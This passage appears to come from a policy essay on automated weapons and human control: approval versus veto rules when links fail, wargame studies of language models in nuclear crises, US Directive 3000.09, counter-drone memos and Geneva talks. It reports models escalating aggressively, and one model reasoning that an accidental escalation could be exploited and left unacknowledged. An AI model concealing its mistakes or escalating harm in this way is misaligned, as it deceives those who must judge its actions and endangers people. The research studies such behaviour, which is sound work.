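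| Link down | Approval is better if a wrongful attack is at least this many times as harmful as an unanswered threat |
|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 0.9 |
| 50% of the time | 16 |

Without automation bias, the threshold was 19 however good the link was. Once the bias is included, a good link strengthens the case for approval, because an approval rule makes better use of a supervisor than a veto rule does. The 30% is illustrative, and neither experiment measured how often people fail to veto a weapon. That rate is worth measuring because it could reverse the choice of rule.

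### Early games with language models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested five language models in similar crises. In each simulation, eight copies of one model each controlled a fictional country, and the researchers scored each action by its severity. All five models tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

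Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, gave a US–China crisis to national security experts and had language models simulate teams of players in the same crisis. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the people and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Because both faced the same crisis, this is better evidence of a difference between people and models than a comparison of separate games.

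These studies are now mainly of historical interest because newer models have replaced the ones they tested. According to Payne, most of them also used single decisions or simplified games. Payne wanted to see what models did over a long crisis in which they could build a reputation.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both models announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice.

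The models could choose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne scored the actions from −95 to 1,000, with limited use of a nuclear weapon at 450, but the models received only written descriptions, not the scores.

In 12 of the games, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory at the deadline won. The other nine had only a general limit of 40 turns. A side could also win earlier by gaining enough territory.

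| Model | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline | Average action without a deadline | Average action with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

The win counts exclude games between two copies of the same model. GPT-5.2 rarely reached 450 in games without a deadline but reached it in every game with one. The other two models were about equally aggressive with and without a deadline, so the results do not support a general claim that deadlines make language models escalate.

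Even for GPT-5.2, deadlines may not explain the results. It lost six games, including all four without a deadline. If deadlines made no difference, all four would be among the losses by chance about 3% of the time. But the scenarios also differed. Those without deadlines were about alliances and shifts in power, while those with deadlines included an imminent nuclear strike and an attempt to overthrow the government. The first-strike prompt included the statement that success "requires decisive nuclear action".

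Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from the scenario's. He reports that GPT-5.2 showed restraint in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, before he enforced the deadline. This supports his explanation, but his list of games without deadlines doesn't include that scenario. Running each scenario with and without a deadline would separate the two effects.

These deadlines also differ from the short decision windows of missile defence. An announced limit of 15 turns means that a model will lose its chance to win, but it does not reduce the time the model has to work on each turn. The games can therefore show how a model responds to a last chance, but not whether it makes more mistakes when it has only seconds to answer.

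### Accidents in the simulation

Payne also built accidents into the games. Whenever a model chose an action at the level of nuclear signalling or above, the simulation had a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe. The chance depended on the model's estimate of how likely a miscalculation was. The simulation disclosed the accident only to the model whose action had changed, though that model could tell its opponent.

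Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. That rate mostly reflects the games' settings, because a game with 20 actions that each carry a 10% risk of an accident has an 88% chance of at least one.

GPT-5.2 launched an all-out nuclear attack in two games, both times by accident. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and several nuclear strikes on military targets in the other. The simulation turned both choices into attacks on the enemy's cities. Payne describes these attacks as GPT-5.2's choices in some footnotes, but he makes clear in the main text that they were accidents. Only Gemini deliberately chose an all-out attack.

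GPT-5.2 may have had a limit it would not cross, but it chose actions just below that limit, where a small mistake would be enough to cross it. A commander who relies on a final threshold faces the same problem.

Some models tried to take advantage of accidents. In one game, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its accidental escalation might make the opponent think it was willing to act unpredictably. A side that reasons this way has a motive not to admit its mistakes. That would make real accidents more dangerous, because the other side would have to treat a mistaken shot as deliberate.

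The random accidents could help measure how one action triggers another. Researchers could compare an opponent's next move after an accident with its next move when the same original choice was carried out unchanged. Any difference would come from the accident. With enough games, this comparison would estimate something close to q, the chance in the flash-war formula that one action provokes another, though only for these models and rules.

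### What the scoring rewarded

No model chose any of the eight concessions in the game, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model chose was to return all forces to their original positions, which accounted for about 7% of choices. Payne suggests that training may make models reluctant to concede, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

The scoring rules offer a simpler explanation. On each turn, the side that chose the more severe action gained territory, and it gained more when the gap in severity was larger. A model that made a concession while its opponent kept fighting would therefore lose territory. The models could see how territory had changed on earlier turns, so they could have learned this. They might have made concessions in a game that also rewarded peace.

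The same problem affects Payne's finding that 95% of the games involved tactical nuclear use. He counts every action scored at 450 or above, but the actions at 850 and 950 are threats of a strategic attack, so some of those games may have involved a threat but no nuclear explosion.

Payne also concludes that threats rarely worked, because the opponent chose a less severe action on the next turn after only 27% of 285 conditional threats. Whether 27% is low depends on how often opponents backed down without being threatened. If they did so 10% of the time, the threats worked fairly well.

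Payne's 95% is not directly comparable with the 9% of Schneider's teams that used nuclear weapons in the second scenario. Schneider's players made one plan for each scenario and had no opponent or score, while Payne's models played for up to 40 turns under rules that rewarded escalation. If the two groups had swapped games, people might have used nuclear weapons more often and models less often.

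### Which results have held up

Schneider and colleagues ran the same game 12 times in 11 settings, so their main results do not depend on one group of players. As far as the published accounts show, no independent team has yet confirmed those results with a different game. Lin-Greenberg found restraint after the loss of a drone in both wargames and surveys, but both sets of results come from the same researcher.

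Several research groups have found that language models escalate in simulated crises. They used different models, prompts and scoring, so the studies share a pattern but are not replications of one another. Payne sees similar "personalities" in his 2025 study with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, in which earlier models made nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated games of cooperation and betrayal. OpenAI's models were highly cooperative in that study, just as GPT-5.2 was restrained in the nuclear games without deadlines. The games with deadlines show how much a change of setting can disrupt such a pattern.

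Nobody in these experiments could die or start a real war. This matters most for findings that players acted boldly, since people may take risks in a game that they would be afraid to take in office. However, games do hold people's attention better than surveys. In a study by Schneider and colleagues, 97.5% of wargame players correctly answered questions about the scenario, compared with 73% of people who received the same scenario in a survey.

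Language models are also very different from air defence software such as Patriot's, which does not factor in reputation or the enemy's resolve. Payne's results are more relevant to software that advises commanders on what an enemy intends or how to respond. He says nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, but he expects AI to play a growing part in choosing targets and judging the risk of escalation.

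### Testing lost links directly

Neither Schneider's players nor Payne's models lost contact with their own forces. An experiment on lost links could put small crews at simulated air defence consoles, with a headquarters that has flight plans the crews cannot see. Researchers would randomly assign each crew a link that worked, delayed messages or failed, and one of three rules for firing: only with approval, unless headquarters objects, or under a permission that expires after a few minutes.

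The crews would face a mix of missiles, airliners and friendly aircraft, and researchers would count wrongful attacks and unanswered threats under each combination. The counts would show whether approval and veto rules give such different results when a link fails, and whether supervisors make more mistakes when staying silent is enough to approve an attack.

Other players could represent the country whose aircraft the crew had fired on. Some would learn only that the crew had fired, while others would also receive a message saying that a lost communications link was the cause. Comparing their responses would show whether an explanation can stop an accident from widening a conflict.

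Such an experiment would need many people. If 20% of crews fired on a friendly aircraft under one rule and 10% under another, researchers would need about 200 crews under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With five people in a crew, that is about 2,000 people, more than three times as many as Schneider and colleagues recruited over two years. Testing every combination of link and rule would require more people.

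Each crew could make many decisions in a session, so the experiment would need fewer crews. But frequent alarms would keep the crews alert, while real operators may wait months for an alarm. Long, quiet shifts would be more realistic but far more expensive.

These experiments can use simple equipment. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues adapted a commercial tabletop game to compare remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles. A similar game could include jamming that cuts off the remote operators. Language models could play thousands of rounds cheaply and help researchers choose which conditions to test on people. The models could not replace human players, because Lamparth and colleagues found that models and experts respond differently to the same crisis.

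## Rules in force: what states allow machines to do unasked

Governments have written their rules for automated weapons without results from experiments like these. A rule does little good if nobody can check whether a military obeys it, or if obeying it takes longer than the decision window. The main U.S. rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It does not cover mines, unarmed drones or cyber operations, which fall under separate authorities.

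### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. A captain who studies the day's flight plans and then switches a Phalanx to automatic could meet the requirement.

The US directive on autonomous weapons sets out how the Pentagon may approve weapons that select and engage targets without further human input. Many people inside and outside the Pentagon wrongly believe that the directive bans certain weapons, according to Lawfare. The directive also does not require a human operator in the loop, although a defence official claims in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive an operator "has always been in the loop".

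A weapon must also complete each engagement within limits of time and place that match its commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator, and only the first is possible when the link is down. Losing the link does not by itself require the weapon to end the engagement, so a munition with ten minutes left inside its permitted area may keep searching if the Pentagon approved it for that use.

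The directive has no separate clause on lost communications. It mentions jamming and "communications degradation" only in its definition of "failure", among causes such as human error and decoys. Designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures. The directive defines this as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, and states that it does not mean "never engaging targets". Each programme can therefore choose whether its weapon holds fire or keeps firing when contact is lost.

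The 2012 version explicitly barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from picking new targets if communications were degraded or lost. Semi-autonomous weapons are those that attack only targets an operator has selected. The 2023 version dropped that rule's wording. The practical effect may be small, because a weapon that picks its own targets whenever its link fails has an autonomous mode and generally needs senior approval. But designers now have to infer this from definitions that depend on what a weapon is "intended" to do. Tan points out that some weapons the Pentagon fields as semi-autonomous could act autonomously, and that only policy prevents them from doing so.

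Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the revision left the original policy largely unchanged and called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

### A remote battery loses its link

Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and again before the military fields it. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

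Supervised systems are exempt from the review if they protect crewed ships and vehicles, or occupied installations, against time-critical or saturation attacks. Supervised systems that defend deployed drones and drone boats are also exempt. These systems may select equipment as a target, but not people. Testing, legal review and the limits on time and place still apply.

The exemption is narrower than the debate about missile defence implies. Golden Dome's boost-phase interceptors would probably need the senior review if they fired automatically, because a city is not obviously an "installation" and nobody can supervise a space-based interceptor that fires with no decision time.

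Suppose a battery defends an air base while its crew sits 250 miles away, an arrangement the Army has considered for Los Angeles. The commander has authorised automatic fire within 20 km of the base until 3 a.m. At 2.40, during a drone raid, jamming cuts the link. The battery may still fire at a drone that comes within 12 km. The time and place limits also do not stop it from firing at a friendly transport aircraft that has a dead transponder and matches the same criteria at 2.50. The battery must stop firing at 3 a.m. even if the raid continues, because no operator can extend the permission.

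The definition of a supervised weapon could change that result. It requires operators to be able to step in before the damage becomes unacceptable, "including in the event of a weapon system failure", and degraded communications count as a cause of failure. On this reading, a battery that keeps firing when its crew cannot reach it is not supervised. The Army would have to give someone at the base a stop switch, program the battery to hold fire when it loses contact, or submit the design for senior review.

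A lawyer for the programme could reply that the definition concerns how a system is designed, and that a battery with backup links meets it even if an enemy jams them all. One added sentence in the directive could settle this by requiring every weapon's approval to specify what the weapon does when its link fails. The directive does suit short decision windows, because officials set the limits before a raid and nobody has to consult it during one.

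### Who can check

The directive requires "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against a realistic enemy. Patriot batteries in 2003 may have wrongly engaged friendly aircraft about once in every million observations. To show with 95% confidence that a new system errs less often, testers would need about 3 million realistic observations without an error. Simulations could supply that many, but they would cover only the situations somebody thought to include. Officials therefore have to judge what counts as sufficient.

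Outsiders can rarely examine that judgement. Nine months after the revised directive took effect, DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the Pentagon was staying quiet about its senior reviews. Lawfare cites a 2019 report to Congress, according to which no weapon was known to have gone through one. Few weapons may have needed a review, or the reviews may have been secret.

In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported on a survey of officials responsible for ten military AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said that their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Directive 3000.09 requires a monitoring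 regime before the military fields a weapon that requires senior review. But some of the ten projects were not weapons and some were at an early stage, so the survey does not show that anyone broke the directive.

The Pentagon also has limited capacity to oversee its AI. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in its implementation plan were unfinished in April. The directive relies on that plan for its definition of "robust AI".

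### The update due in September 2026

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* of 5 June 2026 gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before.

The deadline fell on 3 September. No revised text appears to be public as of early December 2026, so people outside the government cannot tell whether the Pentagon missed the deadline or revised the directive without publishing it. The Pentagon approved its new targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, and NDTV reports that the latest public edition dates from 2018. If the directive has not been revised, the 2023 version still applies.

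The memorandum gives conflicting guidance on what an update should do. It orders agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Nobody can monitor or correct a weapon that has lost its link, so a strict reading of that definition would restrict such weapons more than the 2023 directive does.

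Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, expected looser rules. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that the United States could lose access to bases or airspace in allied countries after such an incident, which gives an adversary a reason to cause one by manipulating a weapon. This is plausible because jamming can cause such mistakes. Gallego asked how the Pentagon would prevent this, but none of his six questions was about what a weapon should do when its link fails.

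Michael Horowitz, the strategist who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that he was less worried because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. He still wants Congress to write human judgement over the use of force into law. The Senate's defence bill, which had not reached the floor when NOTUS reported on it in June, would have done some of this and required the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. Such reports could begin to fill the gap left by accident inquiries, which overlook most near misses.

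### Buying faster and firing faster

Officials make two arguments for speed. In a January speech, Hegseth complained about committees that take months or years, and said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning systems that do not behave quite as their users intend. The April targeting doctrine, which concerns speed in battle, suggests that fast-moving wars and adversaries' advances in AI may require "completely autonomous systems". The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports a related view, that the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

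Hegseth's argument supports quicker purchasing. A base is exposed while it waits eight months for a counter-drone system, but getting the system sooner does not require letting it fire without approval. The doctrine's argument could justify automatic fire, but only where a person would not have time to decide, as is the case with a ship's gun.

The counter-drone guidance Hegseth signed on 28 September, after a surge in unauthorised drone flights over American bases, is about purchasing and fielding. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the counter-drone task force as saying the group "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat".

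Under the memo, as reported in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, legal reviews should take about 10 days. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials should grant interim approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk, and anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation. Vincent (2026) obtained a corrected version of 5 November, which requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" (*Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

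None of this gives a crew or a machine wider permission to fire. The Pentagon's announcement, published in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, explicitly keeps the existing rules on using counter-drone systems.

Faster approval could still lead to mistaken shots. Patriot's automatic mode relied on logic designed for very different conditions. A counter-drone gun approved after passing its tests at a desert base might similarly be sent to a base beside an airport. The memo would allow a new safety review if an official judged the airport to be a material change, but that official would have to justify the delay.

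Many counter-drone devices are jammers, which can also cut friendly links. The memo calls for quicker decisions on which frequencies these devices may use, helped by software that coordinates military use of the radio spectrum. If the coordination is poor, a base defending itself against drones could cut the links to its own.

The proposed Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September, is also mainly about getting equipment to troops. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that gives the command the mission of building and sustaining large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems. The command is to have an initial capability by 1 October 2027. Creating it fully requires a law, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*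 reports weak support in Congress. Under the memo's fallback, Hegseth would delegate powers he already has.

The new command could change who checks the weapons, though its mission includes no new permission to fire. Under Directive 3000.09, the armed services design and test weapons and certify that operators are trained, while the combatant commands use the weapons as approved. The Pentagon wants the new command to have "service-like authorities". One headquarters might then both test and use drones, and its superiors might judge it by how quickly it fields them. Senior review would still provide an outside check, except on weapons exempt from it.

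### Two more years in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. They decide by consensus, so a single country can block a treaty.

At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, states agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The Turkish outlet A News reports that a group of government experts will write it and recommend its legal status, which could be a binding protocol or something weaker.

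Many participants wanted more than the compromise. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and 163 states had voted in a UN committee the month before for negotiations. The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted treaty negotiations to start immediately. It favours banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restricting the rest. The United States and Russia have long resisted a binding treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the compromise a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible.

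The agreement does not yet restrict any weapon, and the instrument's requirements for when a link fails are still undecided. In 2023 the expert group agreed that states should, where necessary, limit a weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation. The Red Cross has also called for people to be able to intervene and deactivate a weapon in time, which normally requires a working link.

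A strict duty to allow deactivation would ban drones without an antenna, like the one that exploded in Zaporizhzhia. Under a looser duty, a timer that shuts the weapon down might be enough.

Inspectors could check for a receiver more easily than for a timer, because a government could change the timer in software after the inspectors left. But only the timer helps when an enemy is jamming the receiver. A treaty that required both would be partly verifiable and would still limit a weapon that had lost contact. Neither requirement would slow a ship's gun within its decision window, as long as the crew could set the timer to outlast a likely attack.

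### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution that addressed the risks of using AI in nuclear command and called for human control. The United States and Russia voted against it, and General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states.

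A president can keep this commitment even in the six minutes or so that launch on warning allows, but a president who relies on software to determine whether an attack is real has only formal control of the decision. The 2022 American policy is broader than the statement with China. It requires a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision, which would cover the warning as well as the launch.

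No government could easily verify such a promise. Experts still disagree about whether the Soviet Perimeter system needed a crew. A country could also keep a crew in place and train it to launch whenever the screen showed an attack.

The statement may still have some effect inside each government, because an officer who opposes an automated launch system can point to it. It also makes automated threats harder to announce. The team in Schneider's crisis game that planned to announce automatic launches would have had to break such a promise publicly. The Senate bill would go further and forbid the American military to use AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. As a domestic law, it would at least give Congress grounds to demand evidence.

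### Explaining an accident to the other side

In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for communicating about AI incidents. A missile defence crew would have no time to use it, but it could help in the hours after an unintended shot, while leaders decide how to respond.

A call between governments helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The message also has to reach the people who can act on it, which Washington's explanation of its submarine signals apparently failed to do in 1962.

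If a government blames an attack on its weapon's software, the other side may not believe it, because a government that had attacked deliberately could say the same. Records from the weapon would make the claim more credible. They could show its last orders, when the link failed and which software it was running. But a government could forge the records, and genuine ones might reveal how to jam the weapon. The two governments could agree in peacetime on a short list of records to exchange, so that officials would not have to argue about secrecy while deciding whether to retaliate.
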